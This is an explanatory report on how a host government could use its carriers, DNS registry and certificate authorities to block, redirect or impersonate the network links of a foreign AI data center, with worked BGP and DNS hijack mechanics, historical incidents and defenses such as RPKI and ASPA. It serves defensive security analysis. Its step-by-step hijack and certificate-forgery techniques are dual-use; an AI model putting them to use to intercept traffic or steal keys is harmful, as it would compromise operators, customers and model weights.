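# Host-state control of internet routing, DNS and certificates: the risk to AI facilities abroad

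## What an AI facility abroad sends over the network, and what protects it

The government of the country where a data center is located licenses the carriers that link it to the rest of the internet. It often runs or supervises the registry, which records which servers answer for each domain name under the country's own ending, such as .gh for Ghana. It can also put pressure on any certificate authority (CA) in its jurisdiction. CAs sign the digital certificates that computers use to check that they have reached the right machine. A government can use these powers to cut off a data center's traffic, send its machines to the wrong address, and in some circumstances impersonate the other end of a connection.

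AI developers face this problem once they run a data center outside their home country. The company that runs the site is its operator, and the country where it is located is the host state. The best-known example is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. G42, an Emirati AI firm, is building it for OpenAI and Oracle to operate, according to *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025) on the UAE president's website. In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI described the project as the first partnership in a program to help governments build their own AI capacity, so more such sites may follow.

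The cluster was probably not yet running in late 2026. In *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers, listed it on November 23 as under construction, with no power in use. The group expects the first 200 megawatts in December, but that is an extrapolation, because its latest high-resolution satellite image dates from November 2025. Reuters reported that the surrounding 5-gigawatt campus will probably become a network of sites across the country (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Spreading it out would make it harder to bomb but would also add long links that cross the host state's territory.

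According to the same report, the UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, controls G42, the company that builds the halls and, by Epoch AI's estimate, probably owns the chips. That implies nothing about intent. Older and more ordinary examples include the data centers that Amazon Web Services ran in the UAE and Bahrain before Iranian strikes damaged three of them in March 2026.

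A host state can send soldiers to seize the facility, and no network defense helps against that. But a seizure is public and ends the partnership, so a state that wants to keep the partnership and still see what passes through the facility has reason to leave the servers alone and target the network connections instead.

### Five links

Suppose a developer from country A runs one hall of servers in country H. The hall needs at least five kinds of connection:

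- The developer delivers model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model.
- Its staff administer the machines from home, and a server in A releases the cryptographic keys that unlock the weights.
- The hall fetches software updates.
- Customers send requests and receive answers.
- The hall sends logs home, so that staff in A can see what it is doing.

An impostor can stand in for either end of each link, and the two disguises yield different things.

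| Link | Posing as the far end (developer or customer) | Posing as the hall | Blocking the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Feeds the hall an altered model | Receives the model | The hall keeps running an old model |
| Administration and key release | Issues commands to the machines | Obtains the decryption key and staff passwords | Staff lose control; a restarted hall cannot unlock its weights |
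| Software updates | Installs its own code, unless the hall checks a separate signature | Gains little beyond a copy of the software | Known flaws stay open |
| Customer traffic | Uses the service on a customer's account | Reads and alters requests and answers; collects login credentials | The service stops |
| Logs | Reads the hall's internal records | Sends home a clean record during an intrusion | Alarms never arrive |

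The weights are the obvious target for theft. RAND, an American policy research organization, pointed out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that a thief who has them needs only computing power and the model's architecture to run the model without restrictions. The weights run to terabytes, which makes an unexplained copy easier to notice, but the key that decrypts them is only a few dozen bytes. If the developer ships the weights encrypted, anyone who already holds the encrypted file needs only one successful deception on the key-release link to decrypt it.

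Customer traffic may be just as valuable. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) counts a model's inputs and outputs among the assets to protect, because an attacker can use inputs to poison a model and outputs to distill it, which means training an imitation on its answers.

### One connection, step by step

The most sensitive case arises when a machine in the hall restarts and needs its key from a server in country A. The machine looks up the server by name, for example keys.developer.example. Three systems have to work before the key arrives.

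The Domain Name System (DNS) turns the name into a numerical address. The machine queries a resolver, a server that does the lookup. The resolver queries a root server, which refers it to the registry for the name's ending. The registry refers it to the developer's name servers, which return the address. Ordinary DNS answers are unencrypted, and many are unsigned. If the hall uses a resolver that belongs to a carrier in H, the host state can make that resolver return any address. If the hall uses a resolver abroad, the carrier can still forge the reply on its way in, unless the hall encrypts its queries. If the developer has registered its name under H's own ending, the registry can change the referral for users everywhere.

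The Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) then determines how packets reach that address. The internet consists of separately run networks called autonomous systems (ASes), each with its own number. *Securing Internet Applications from Routing Attacks* (Sun, Apostolaki and colleagues, 2020) puts their total at around 67,000. Each AS announces to its neighbors the blocks of addresses, or prefixes, that it can reach, and the neighbors pass the announcements on. When an AS receives several routes to the same prefix, it generally prefers a route through a paying customer to one through a peer, and a route through a peer to one through a provider it has to pay. It breaks ties by choosing the shortest path.

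Routers choose the most specific prefix that matches a packet's destination, regardless of these preferences. If a network announces a block of 1,024 addresses through one neighbor and 256 of the same addresses through another, packets for those 256 take the second route. Many networks ignore announcements of blocks smaller than 256 addresses, so routes more specific than that often don't spread. But by default, networks accept what their neighbors announce, so a carrier that announces another network's prefix can pull in traffic from far outside its own country, as Pakistan Telecom did with YouTube's traffic in 2008.

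Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind the padlock in a browser, lets a machine verify that it has reached the right server, which DNS and BGP do not. The server presents a certificate that binds its name to a public key, and signs part of the opening exchange with the matching private key. The hall's machine checks that the name is the one it asked for, that the certificate has not expired, that the signature fits the key, and that a chain of signatures leads from the certificate to a root certificate in its trust store, the list of top-level CAs it accepts. The two ends agree on fresh session keys and exchange confidential data only after these checks pass.

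If the host state has tampered with the address or the route, this check should expose it, because the impostor has no valid certificate for keys.developer.example unless the state can get one. The state could try in three ways. It can order a CA in its jurisdiction to sign one. It can get its own root certificate into the machine's trust store, after which the machine will accept any certificate the state signs. Or it can ask an honest CA for one and pass the CA's test.

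Most CAs use domain validation, an automated check that the applicant controls the name. In the common web version, the CA gives the applicant a file to publish at a set location on the site, looks up the site's address, fetches the file and, if it is there, signs the certificate. The lookup depends on DNS and the fetch depends on BGP. Certificates are meant to protect against false addresses and routes, but issuing one depends on the same two systems. Sun and colleagues describe researchers who exploited this against five leading CAs, using their own test domains, and got a certificate in as little as 35 seconds. Several hundred CAs can sign for a typical domain, and an attacker needs to fool only one.

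### Where the state stands, and what it can do from there

The host state's carriers bring every packet into and out of the facility, so the state is already *on path*. It can watch or interfere with the traffic without announcing a false route, and nothing shows up in other networks' routing tables. A satellite link or a private cable to the border changes this somewhat. From that position, the state cannot reach traffic that never enters H, such as the checks a certificate authority in a third country makes on the developer's servers in A.

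To get at that traffic, the state has to attract it by having a carrier announce a route that the carrier has no right to announce. This extends the state's reach a long way, but other networks can see the announcement, and some will reject it.

The state may also be able to command an institution. Commanding a carrier gives it both of the abilities just described. Commanding a registry lets it change the DNS answers for names under H's ending without handling any packets. Commanding a CA gives it a certificate but no access to traffic, so it can use the certificate only in combination with one of the other positions.

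Whoever carries the packets can block traffic by dropping them, and cryptography cannot prevent this. Reading the traffic is much harder. An observer of a sound TLS connection learns which addresses are communicating, when, how much they send and usually the server's name, but not the content. A fraudulent certificate does not help decrypt recorded traffic, because modern TLS derives new keys for each session and the certificate's key does not unlock them. To read the content, the state has to impersonate the real server to the facility, completing one TLS session with the facility and another with the server, and passing the data between them. The traffic must pass through the state's control, and the state must have a certificate that the facility accepts at the same time.

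In the table's terms, a host state can usually pose as the hall more easily than as the developer. Some names lead to the hall, such as the address to which customers send their requests. Every connection to such a name ends on H's wires, including the one a CA makes to test control of the name. The host state can therefore answer the test itself and obtain a genuine certificate for the hall, unless the operator has taken precautions. Other names lead to servers in A. A CA outside H checks those over routes that do not normally pass through H's carriers, so the state has to divert the CA's traffic, order a CA to issue the certificate, or plant a root certificate.

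In ordinary TLS, only the server proves its identity, so the hall must also identify itself to the key server some other way. If it sends a password or an access token, an impostor in the middle can capture it and present it to the real key server. If the hall instead signs the session with its own private key, the impostor cannot reuse the signature, because it is valid only for that session. Thiergart and colleagues also call for remote attestation, in which an AI chip signs a statement of its identity and the software it is running, using a key that never leaves the hardware. The statement is strong evidence that a real chip exists somewhere, but an impostor can relay it from the real hall unless the operator ties it to the particular connection.

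The operator configures the machines at both ends of four of the five links, so it can decide which certificates they accept, which routes they use and how they first receive their keys. It has no such control over its customers' software.

### Whether security guidance treats the host state as an attacker

RAND's 2024 report, which influenced most later work, lists 38 ways to steal model weights, including eavesdropping and wiretaps. It defines five security levels, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which might stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. From SL2 up, it calls for weights to be encrypted in transit. The report covers only the theft of weights, not forged logs or intercepted customer requests.

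RAND addressed the host-state problem in two sentences. It wrote that most of its analysis of state attackers assumes a foreign nation working by stealth, and that organizations based in countries whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil would have a "significantly harder time securing their weights". Both descriptions apply to an AI facility abroad, because the host state is foreign to the operator but the facility is on its soil.

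The successors are more detailed about states in general. The SL5 standard, a first draft from March 2026, assumes an adversary with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to spend and a budget of up to $1 billion. Its threat model defines adversaries by their resources and does not treat the state hosting the facility as a separate case. Some of its requirements would still help a great deal. It cuts the protected network off from the internet and allows links between sites only through two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers. These links don't need public DNS or public CAs. Large transfers out of areas that hold weights must go on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether even this can secure a long-distance connection against a nation-state. Their network serves development and internal use, so customer traffic would have to run somewhere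 else.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a design for SL5 sites that serve models, using one-way data links and strict partitioning. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends the 2024 framework to research know-how, where people are the main weak point. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) names nation-states and insiders as the threat. The US standards agency NIST has published a draft standard on AI data centers, SP 800-239, which the law firm Wiley summarizes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

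Writers who discuss foreign sites mostly worry about third parties. Yusuf Mahmood, a research fellow at RAND, told the news outlet Transformer that weights would be significantly harder to secure abroad. The concern in that case was theft by adversaries such as China. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) comes closest to treating the host state as the threat. It warns that host governments may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or alter their operations, and may gain leverage as the sites become costly to leave. It does not discuss routes, domain names or certificates. Brookings plans further papers on how these legal powers differ between countries.

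## How a national carrier redirects traffic

A carrier can redirect the packets it already handles by changing the settings on its own routers. To draw in packets from other networks, it has to announce a false route, and such announcements have left a public record. Much of the debate about that record concerns an 18-minute incident in April 2010.

### How networks pick between a true route and a false one

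Suppose the developer's home network holds the 1,024 addresses from 10.20.0.0 to 10.20.3.255, and the server that releases the hall's keys is at 10.20.1.7. (Real networks use this range only internally, so the example doesn't identify a real operator.) The block is written 10.20.0.0/22 because its addresses share the first 22 of their 32 binary digits. A higher number after the slash means a smaller block. The developer announces the /22, and other networks record paths to it.

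Now a carrier in H announces the same /22 as its own. A network that sells service to the developer receives the true route from a paying customer and keeps it, whatever H's carrier offers. A network that pays a provider to reach the developer but exchanges traffic with H's carrier for free switches to the false route, even if it is longer, because that saves money. Some networks therefore send the developer's traffic to H while others still send it to the developer, and H's share depends largely on which networks its carrier does business with.

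The carrier does better by announcing 10.20.1.0/24, the 256 addresses around the key server. Nobody else announces that block, so the carrier's route has no rival. A network that accepts the /24 also keeps the true /22, but its routers use the most specific match for each packet. Packets for 10.20.1.7 therefore go to H, while packets for 10.20.2.7 still go to the developer. The developer can win back some of the lost traffic by announcing the same /24, after which business preference and path length decide again. Announcing a smaller block would often fail, because many networks discard anything smaller than a /24. If an operator announces its sensitive addresses as a /24 from the start, those networks will also discard any smaller block a hijacker announces.

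Once the packets arrive, the carrier can drop them, answer them itself or send them on. CAIDA's *HIJACKS* project calls these outcomes a black hole, impersonation and interception, respectively. Interception is the hardest to arrange. The carrier has told its neighbors that it has a route to the destination, so any neighbor that accepted this false route will send a captured packet straight back. To deliver the packet, the carrier needs at least one neighbor that still uses the true route. With such a neighbor, the connection continues with at most a noticeable delay.

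A route leak can send traffic to the same place without any false claim. The leaking network learns a real route from one neighbor and passes it to another that should not have received it. In June 2019, a leak sent European traffic through China Telecom. *Large European routing leak sends traffic through China Telecom* (2019), published by APNIC, the address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, reports that the leaked routes included 150 prefixes of the French carrier Bouygues Telecom. All 150 still had Bouygues as their origin, but 127 were more specific than the routes already in circulation, so they drew traffic wherever networks accepted them, and users in Europe saw their connections cross China.

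### China Telecom, April 8, 2010

For about 18 minutes on April 8, 2010, a China Telecom data-center network, AS 23724, announced itself as the origin of tens of thousands of other organizations' prefixes. China Telecom's main network, AS 4134, passed the announcements on to neighboring networks abroad. Estimates of the number of prefixes vary because no observer receives every announcement. *Characterizing Large-scale Routing Anomalies* (Gill, 2012) gives 50,000, and *China Hijacks 15% of Internet Traffic?* (Labovitz, 2010) gives 40,000. Silicon UK's *Experts Say China Web Traffic Hijack Was 'Overhyped'* gives 37,000, compared with the network's usual total of about 40.

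The first diagnosis, *AS23724 oops?* (Thomas, 2010), was posted the same day to a mailing list of North American network operators. Thomas, of the security firm Team Cymru, searched for a single path pattern and found 15,210 prefixes, 9,598 of them Chinese. The prefixes ran almost in sequence from the bottom of the address space to the top. Thomas leaned toward a "big oops" as the explanation. An attacker with a list of targets would be unlikely to go through the address space in numerical order.

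The dispute over the "15 percent" began in November, with the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2010 Report to Congress* (2010). The Commission, which advises Congress, wrote that servers around the world had adopted the false paths, "routing all traffic to about 15 percent of the Internet's destinations" through China. It listed the Senate, the armed services, NASA, Microsoft and IBM among those affected. It also wrote that the evidence "does not clearly indicate whether it was perpetrated intentionally", and that it had no way to determine what, if anything, Chinese firms had done with the data. Within a day, the news report *Internet traffic 'hijacked' to China servers, says US report* (2010) had misstated the figure as 15 percent of the internet's "entire traffic", rather than of its destinations.

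Arbor Networks collected traffic figures from carriers around the world, and data from 80 of them showed no significant jump in traffic to the Chinese network that day. Craig Labovitz, then the company's chief scientist, estimated that 1 to 3 gigabits per second was diverted, on an internet carrying 80 to 100 terabits per second. He put the share at about 0.015 percent, but his own inputs give at most 0.004 percent. The 15 percent figure makes sense only as a share of routes. The global table then held about 340,000 routes, so 40,000 false ones are 12 percent of it and 50,000 are 15 percent.

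A share of routes is a poor measure of traffic, because a false route diverts packets only in networks that receive it and prefer it. According to the monitoring service BGPmon, quoted by Silicon UK, only about 10 percent of the routes spread outside China. Many of the prefixes were Chinese, and prefixes differ enormously in how much traffic they attract. The Commission's own sentence was also wrong, since "all traffic" to those destinations would have been diverted only if every network had chosen the false route. Labovitz understated the diversion when he told Silicon UK that nobody in Europe was diverted, because Gill found Deutsche Telekom choosing China Telecom's route for 13,970 prefixes.

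The low total offers the operator of an AI facility little reassurance, because a key release takes only a few kilobytes and an attacker who diverted only that would barely change measured traffic. The Commission reported a related suggestion from Danny McPherson, Arbor's chief security officer, that the sheer volume of traffic could have served to hide one targeted attack.

### Accident or attack

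Gill's post for Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, summarized a study that Hiran, Carlsson and Gill presented the next year in *Characterizing Large-scale Routing Anomalies* (2013). They used only public data, which came from Route Views, an archive of BGP announcements, and from a research project called iPlane, which supplied traceroutes. A traceroute lists the routers that a packet passes through. They checked whether the false announcements singled out particular countries, whether they were more specific than the real ones, and how packets got back out of China.

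They found no sign of targeting. The hijacked prefixes roughly followed the worldwide distribution, with more from China and the Asia-Pacific region than chance would give and fewer from the United States. More-specific announcements were rare as well. About 21 percent of the prefixes, 9,082 in all, were longer than anything in the existing tables, but 95 percent of those belonged to China Telecom itself. Once Hiran and colleagues had set aside the three networks with the most cases, 86 remained, under 1 percent. They took this as support for a leak, meaning that a router had spilled its list of known prefixes. (In the stricter sense it was a hijack, because AS 23724 named itself as the origin.)

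The scarcity of more-specific routes is weaker evidence against interception than it looks. An attacker who wants to black-hole or impersonate a target would use them, but one who wants to intercept traffic has a reason to avoid them. Every neighboring network tends to prefer a more-specific route, which leaves the attacker no path for sending the traffic on to the victim. The geography is stronger evidence.

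The interception did not have to be planned. Gill counted 44 networks that sent traffic toward China Telecom, and in 98 percent of cases China Telecom's path was shorter than the one they had been using. AT&T, for example, had a four-hop path to a Verizon Wireless prefix through the American carrier Level 3, and China Telecom offered a three-hop path. Level 3 received the same route from China Telecom but did not use it, because Verizon was its paying customer and China Telecom only a peer. Traffic from AT&T could therefore enter China Telecom's network, leave through Level 3 and reach Verizon. In 54 percent of the 357 traceroutes that showed interception, the neighbor that carried traffic out of China Telecom had kept its old route because it was shorter, and in 39 percent because it led to a customer.

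A trace that one operator posted in the mailing-list thread *FUD* shows packets leaving London, passing through three China Telecom routers and continuing through Level 3 to Verizon. The trip took 525 milliseconds, when it normally took no more than 110.

Hiran and colleagues concluded that the data supported an accident but did not rule out malice. China Telecom denied the hijack. Carolyn Bartholomew, the Commission's vice chairman, said that the sophistication, size and targets of such attacks suggested some state support, according to IEEE Spectrum's *China Telecom Denies It Hijacked the Internet* (2010). The analysis of the prefixes does not support her point about the targets. An accident seems the better explanation, but the incident showed that a large carrier with many foreign neighbors can intercept traffic between two other countries without intending to.

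### The claim of a longer pattern

Eight years later Demchak and Shavitt (2018), in *China's Maxim*, argued that China Telecom had been doing this on purpose. Chris Demchak taught at the US Naval War College, and Yuval Shavitt at Tel Aviv University had founded a company that monitors routes. They pointed to China Telecom's ten points of presence in North America, sites where it exchanges traffic with local networks, and described four diversions through China:

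- Traffic from Canada to South Korean government sites, for about six months from February 2016.
- Traffic from the United States to a bank's headquarters in Milan, for nine hours in October 2016. It never arrived.
- Traffic from Sweden and Norway to an American news organization's network in Japan, for about six weeks in April and May 2017.
- Traffic from Italy to a financial company in Thailand, several times between April and July 2017.

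They gave no technical details. They argued that the diversions were intentional because the routes were absurdly long and because of how long the diversions lasted. They wrote that the Scandinavian diversion went on too long to be an accident.

Network operators could test that claim because the archives are public. In a mailing-list discussion that Harley H (2018) opened about the paper, the engineer Tore Anderson reported that the Scandinavian case began when the Korean carrier SK Broadband leaked routes from Verizon's Asia-Pacific network to China Telecom. China Telecom passed them to the Swedish carrier Telia, and neither China Telecom nor Telia filtered them out. Anderson considered this a standard leak followed by sloppy filtering. He had not looked at the other three cases.

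Doug Madory, who directed internet analysis at Oracle, confirmed the diversions but took no position on the motive. He said Verizon's Asia-Pacific routes had run partly through China Telecom from December 2015 to April 2018, according to Chirgwin's *Oracle 'net-watcher agrees, China Telecom is a repeat offender for misdirecting traffic*. Some traffic between two points in the United States passed through mainland China. Carriers installed filters that cut the spread of the routes by 90 percent, but networks connected directly to China Telecom still received them, according to Packt Hub's *China Telecom misdirected internet traffic, says Oracle report*.

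Madory's case removes the main support for Demchak and Shavitt's inference, because if an ordinary leak can last more than two years, six weeks doesn't prove design. The Milan case is also weak evidence. They interpret nine hours of shifting routes as attackers struggling to send the traffic on to its destination, but a misconfigured network would look much the same. None of this exonerates the carrier. The distinction also matters less to an operator than to a diplomat, because a state can copy foreign traffic passing through its carrier whether or not it planned the diversion.

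### When a host state needs BGP

A host state can interfere with the hall's links without making a route announcement, because its carriers already carry the hall's traffic. It can also impersonate the hall by having a carrier deliver packets addressed to the hall to a different machine.

To pose as the developer's home server, the state also needs the carrier to redirect the hall's packets for 10.20.1.7, which would otherwise leave the country. The carrier only has to add one route to its own routers, for 10.20.1.7/32, pointing to a machine in H. Because this route covers only that address, it overrides every broader route. Foreign networks don't have to accept the route, and it never reaches them. If the hall also buys service from a second carrier, the state gives that carrier the same order or has the two carriers exchange the route over BGP inside the country.

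The state needs to announce a false route abroad only to redirect traffic that its carriers don't already handle. That traffic consists of a foreign CA's checks on the developer's home servers, requests to those servers from customers outside the host state, traffic between the developer's home country and a facility in a third country, and anything the hall sends by satellite or private cable.

Unlike an internal route, a route announced abroad can leave a public record, because public archives store the announcements their feeds receive. Anderson used such archives to reconstruct the Scandinavian leak more than a year afterward. A state that wants to keep its AI partnership would therefore rely on internal routes for daily use and save foreign announcements for something brief and valuable. The obvious candidate is an attack on a CA's domain check, like the one Sun and colleagues describe.

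Turkey used the internal method in 2014. Around March 20 the government asked internet providers to block Twitter by making their DNS resolvers return false addresses. Users switched to public resolvers abroad, especially Google's. Turk Telekom then created /32 routes for the resolvers of Google, OpenDNS and Level 3. It also set up servers that answered in their place, as BGPmon's *Turkey Hijacking IP addresses for popular Global DNS providers* reported on March 29.

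Bortzmeyer (2014), in *Hijacking of public DNS servers in Turkey, through routing*, tested this with RIPE Atlas, a network of measuring devices hosted by volunteers. He had the devices query Google's resolver for Twitter's address. A hundred devices worldwide got addresses that belonged to Twitter. Of the ten in Turkey, eight got a Turk Telekom address, and they got the same one for YouTube. At least one of the two exceptions was on a network that tunneled all its traffic to a server abroad. Bortzmeyer then had the devices look up a name that returns the address of the resolver making the query. For the same eight devices, that address belonged to a Turk Telekom machine, so the substitute server was resolving names itself and not forwarding queries to Google.

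Lesser-known foreign resolvers still gave correct answers from inside Turkey, which ruled out a device that rewrote DNS answers in transit, as China's filters do. Turk Telekom's public router display showed the /32 route with no AS path, because the carrier had inserted it through its internal routing system rather than through BGP.

Aben (2014), in *A RIPE Atlas View of Internet Meddling in Turkey*, used reply times to confirm that the fake server was inside Turkey. Replies from "Google" began reaching some of the devices in under 10 milliseconds, too fast for a signal to leave the country and return. When the real service came back on the evening of April 7, one device's replies took about 87 milliseconds. The fake server had stopped redirecting Twitter users on April 3 but kept answering in Google's place for four more days. Aben, who works at the European address registry, found no trace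 of the diversion in the registry's global routing data.

An AI hall would be an easier target than a country's Twitter users, because the carrier would have to change the route for only one customer. The operator could watch for its home server suddenly answering too quickly, the same clue Aben found, but a careful impostor would add a delay. A false route alone would not be enough to impersonate a key server, though, because a key server has to present a certificate, whereas plain DNS in 2014 gave users no way to check who was answering.

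### What origin validation catches

The standard defense against false origins is the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), a system of signed records about who holds which addresses. The holder of a block publishes a Route Origin Authorization (ROA), which names the AS that may originate the block and the smallest piece the AS may announce. A router that performs origin validation checks each incoming route against these records, rejecting routes that conflict with them and accepting routes for which no record exists.

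Say the developer's home network is AS 64500, and its ROA allows that AS to announce 10.20.0.0/22 and nothing smaller. If H's carrier announces the block with itself as origin, validating routers reject the route. They would also have rejected the China Telecom announcements of 2010 wherever the victims had published ROAs. The carrier can get around this by putting AS 64500 at the end of the path, as though it had a direct link to the developer. Origin validation ignores the rest of the path, so the route passes.

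The effect of the forgery depends on how the developer wrote the ROA. If it permits only the /22, a forged /24 fails validation, and a forged /22 passes but has to compete with the true route, with an extra hop in its path. If the ROA allows announcements down to /24 but the developer announces only the /22, a forged /24 is valid and has no competing route of that length. In 2026 hijackers used a loose record of this kind to divert traffic for the software product Virtualizor, and every validating router marked their route as valid, according to Ipregistry's *A 33-Hour BGP Hijack Passed RPKI, Fooled Let's Encrypt, and Shipped Malware*. Tashi's *The Puzzle Pieces*, a talk for network operators in South Asia, recommended a free remedy, which is to publish records that cover only what a network announces and, for unused blocks, a record naming AS 0, which means that nobody may originate them.

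A network that uses origin validation can also still lose traffic when other networks don't use it. Suppose a validating network rejects the carrier's false /24 and keeps the true /22. It forwards a packet for 10.20.1.7 along the true route to the next network, which does not validate and has accepted the /24. That network sends the packet to H. The validating network loses the traffic even though its own routing tables contain no false route. *Stealthy BGP Hijacking Risk* (2026), a draft at the IETF, the body that writes internet standards, describes this situation and predicts that adoption of origin validation will stay incomplete for the foreseeable future.

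Still, the records do reduce hijacking. In the third quarter of 2026, the number of networks that carried out hijacks was 38.2 percent lower than a year earlier, according to figures from the security company Curator in ComNews' *CURATOR зафиксировал аномальный рост числа глобальных BGP-инцидентов* (2026). Curator credits the spread of ROAs. Origin validation doesn't address route leaks, and the number of networks that leaked routes fell by only 6.4 percent.

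### The 2026 campaign against Chinese carriers

In a campaign against Chinese carriers from June to October 2026, a hijacker moved from false origins to false paths. Mingwei Zhang reconstructed the campaign from public archives in BGPKIT's *A 2026 BGP Hijack Campaign Against Chinese ISPs* (2026).

From June 10 to July 7, two networks, AS 402425 and AS 198474, falsely announced themselves as the origin of 13 /24 blocks inside the address space of China Mobile, China Unicom and China Telecom. None of the 13 blocks had a route origin authorization (ROA), so validating routers had no basis for rejecting the false routes. The announcements came in bursts with a median length of 5.5 minutes, which left people little time to react but was long enough for a certificate authority's automated check. Twelve of the 13 false routes would now fail validation, and the remaining block still has no ROA.

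On July 19 the method changed. The new paths ended in the real Chinese carrier, with AS 402425 inserted just before it to look like the carrier's provider. One path was 852 41095 402425 4837, where 4837 is China Unicom. Because the origin was genuine, validation returned the same result as for a legitimate route. The 13 blocks in the earlier phase covered 3,328 addresses, while the first six forged paths covered about 1.44 million. On August 1 Zhang counted 1,294 China Mobile prefixes. The number then settled at 225, fell to 76, and dropped to zero after October 14.

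Zhang nearly missed this phase because he first searched for AS 402425 and AS 198474 only as origins, which made the campaign appear to end on July 7. When he searched for them anywhere in the path, he found that it had continued for almost three more months. An operator that watches only for unexpected origins of its own prefixes would miss such activity too.

AS 402425 was a minor network. In a mid-June snapshot, it announced only two leased /24s besides the three Chinese blocks. It depended on other networks to carry its routes, and those networks changed several times, from the transit company IPTP to peers at exchanges in Singapore and finally to the large American carrier Cogent. A national carrier, by contrast, already has foreign neighbors that accept its routes every day.

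### What path validation would add

Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) extends the signed records from origins to links. Each AS publishes a list of its providers. A router can then check a route's path hop by hop from the origin and reject the route if a network appears as the provider of one that has not listed it. If China Unicom had published such a list, networks that received the forged path from a customer or a peer would have rejected it. Routes received from a provider get a looser check, because a legitimate path may go up through providers to a large carrier and then down through customers.

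ASPA also detects route leaks. A route normally travels up from customer to provider, crosses at most one link between peers, and then travels down to customers. A leaked route goes down and then up again, which networks can see from the provider lists. IETF's *ASPA analysis* (2026), another draft, includes both leaks and forged origins among the problems the method can detect. Curator described ASPA as still in early adoption, so an operator can publish its list now but can't count on distant networks to check it.

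A simpler check guards against some invented paths by having a router refuse any route whose path does not begin with the neighbor that sent it. In April 2026 hijackers announced routes with entirely invented paths. One path placed the number of the network company Cloudflare next to that of a network it had no connection with, as Cloudflare's *Enforcing the First AS in BGP AS_PATHs* confirmed. Tashi traced part of that incident to a network that had skipped this check. The check does little against a national carrier, which can put its own number first and invent the rest.

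ASPA has a weakness when a facility abroad shares an AS number with the operator's home servers. The hall needs a carrier in H, so the operator has to list that carrier as a provider of the shared AS, which authorizes it for the home servers too. The carrier can then announce the home prefixes with a path that claims a direct link to the operator, and both checks pass because the origin is right and the provider is on the list. Giving the hall its own AS number and addresses closes this gap, because the operator then has no reason to list anyone in H as a provider for its home network. Neither check stops a /32 that the hall's carrier sets up inside its own network. Bortzmeyer made the same point about Turkey in his slides, noting that RPKI would not have helped.

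## How a state can falsify DNS answers

A false DNS answer makes the sender put the wrong address on its packets, whereas a false route takes correctly addressed packets to the wrong machine. Routers deliver the misaddressed packets to the address they carry. Origin and path validation can't detect this because no network has announced a false route.

### The resolver, the wire and the registry

H can interfere with a lookup such as the one for keys.developer.example at the resolver, on the connections between the machines involved and, for names under H's own top-level domain, at the registry.

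Most customers use their carrier's resolver. A carrier in H can set its resolver to return a false address for one name and correct answers for all others. Only people who use that resolver get the false address. An operator can avoid this by running its own resolver inside the hall or by using one abroad. Turkish users switched to foreign resolvers in 2014, but Turk Telekom then impersonated those too.

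If the hall uses a different resolver, the carrier can still forge the unencrypted replies in transit. A resolver accepts a reply if it comes from the expected address, arrives at the right port and repeats a 16-bit number from the query. An attacker who can't see the query has to guess that number from 65,536 possibilities. Modern resolvers also choose the port at random, so a blind guess succeeds roughly once in four billion tries. H's carrier can see the query, so it can copy both values into a forged reply and deliver it before the real one. *Retroactive Identification of Targeted DNS Infrastructure Hijacking* (Akiwate, Sommese and colleagues, 2022) calls this query interception. It calls the blind version cache poisoning, because the resolver stores the false answer and gives it to all its users.

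The state can forge DNS answers in transit only for lookups that cross H, but these may include lookups from other countries as well as the hall's own. If the developer keeps its name servers in H, perhaps in the same hall, lookups of its names from every other country arrive over H's carriers, and the state can forge the answers. The developer can prevent this by keeping its name servers elsewhere.

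The registry for H's own domain ending can affect answers much more widely. For each domain under that ending, it publishes name server (NS) records, which list the servers that answer for the domain. If the registry replaces the developer's servers with the state's, resolvers in every country follow the new records once their stored copies of the old ones expire, even if none of their traffic crosses H. The state's servers can copy all the developer's real records and falsify a single address. They can also return the false address only to selected resolvers, such as those of a certificate authority, so that everyone else sees nothing unusual.

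H's registry has no direct control over developer.com. But if developer.com uses a name server called ns1.hosting.h, where .h stands for H's top-level domain, the registry can point that name to a different server and so falsify answers for developer.com. An operator therefore has to check the names of its name servers as well as its own domain.

### The September 2026 registry hijacks

In late September 2026, attackers compromised the registries for the country-code top-level domains (ccTLDs) .gh (Ghana), .sl (Sierra Leone) and .as (American Samoa). They changed authoritative DNS records and obtained genuine certificates for several Google domains and domains of other organizations. Google disclosed the attacks on October 6 in *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026). The attackers had not broken into Google's systems, and Google had no reason to think that the certificate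 authorities had done anything wrong.

The CAs had run their usual domain validation, which can use the domain's website or its DNS records. In the DNS version, the applicant publishes a random value in the domain's records (Fadda, 2026, *Certificati veri per domini falsi*). An attacker who controls the records for google.com.gh can pass the DNS check by publishing the value, or the web check by sending the CA to their own website.

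The Australian news site iTnews compared the public certificate logs with Chrome's blocklist and counted 32 unauthorized certificates, issued between September 22 and 27. CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates* reported the count but noted that nobody had independently reproduced it. The issuers included Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit CA that issues free certificates automatically, and ZeroSSL, a service of the CA Sectigo. Cloudflare's CA issued one for a domain associated with another large technology company.

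The Hacker News' *Attackers Hijack .gh, .sl, and .as Registries to Obtain Certificates* (2026) covered only a small set of Google and YouTube names. It found 12 certificates for seven domains, 11 of them from Let's Encrypt:

| Ending | Google and YouTube certificates | First and last log entries | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| .gh | 2 | September 22, 11:03 and 11:59 | September 26 |
| .sl | 6 | September 25, 04:36 and 06:07 | One on September 26, five on October 1 |
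| .as | 4 | September 27, 03:33 and 04:37 | October 1 |

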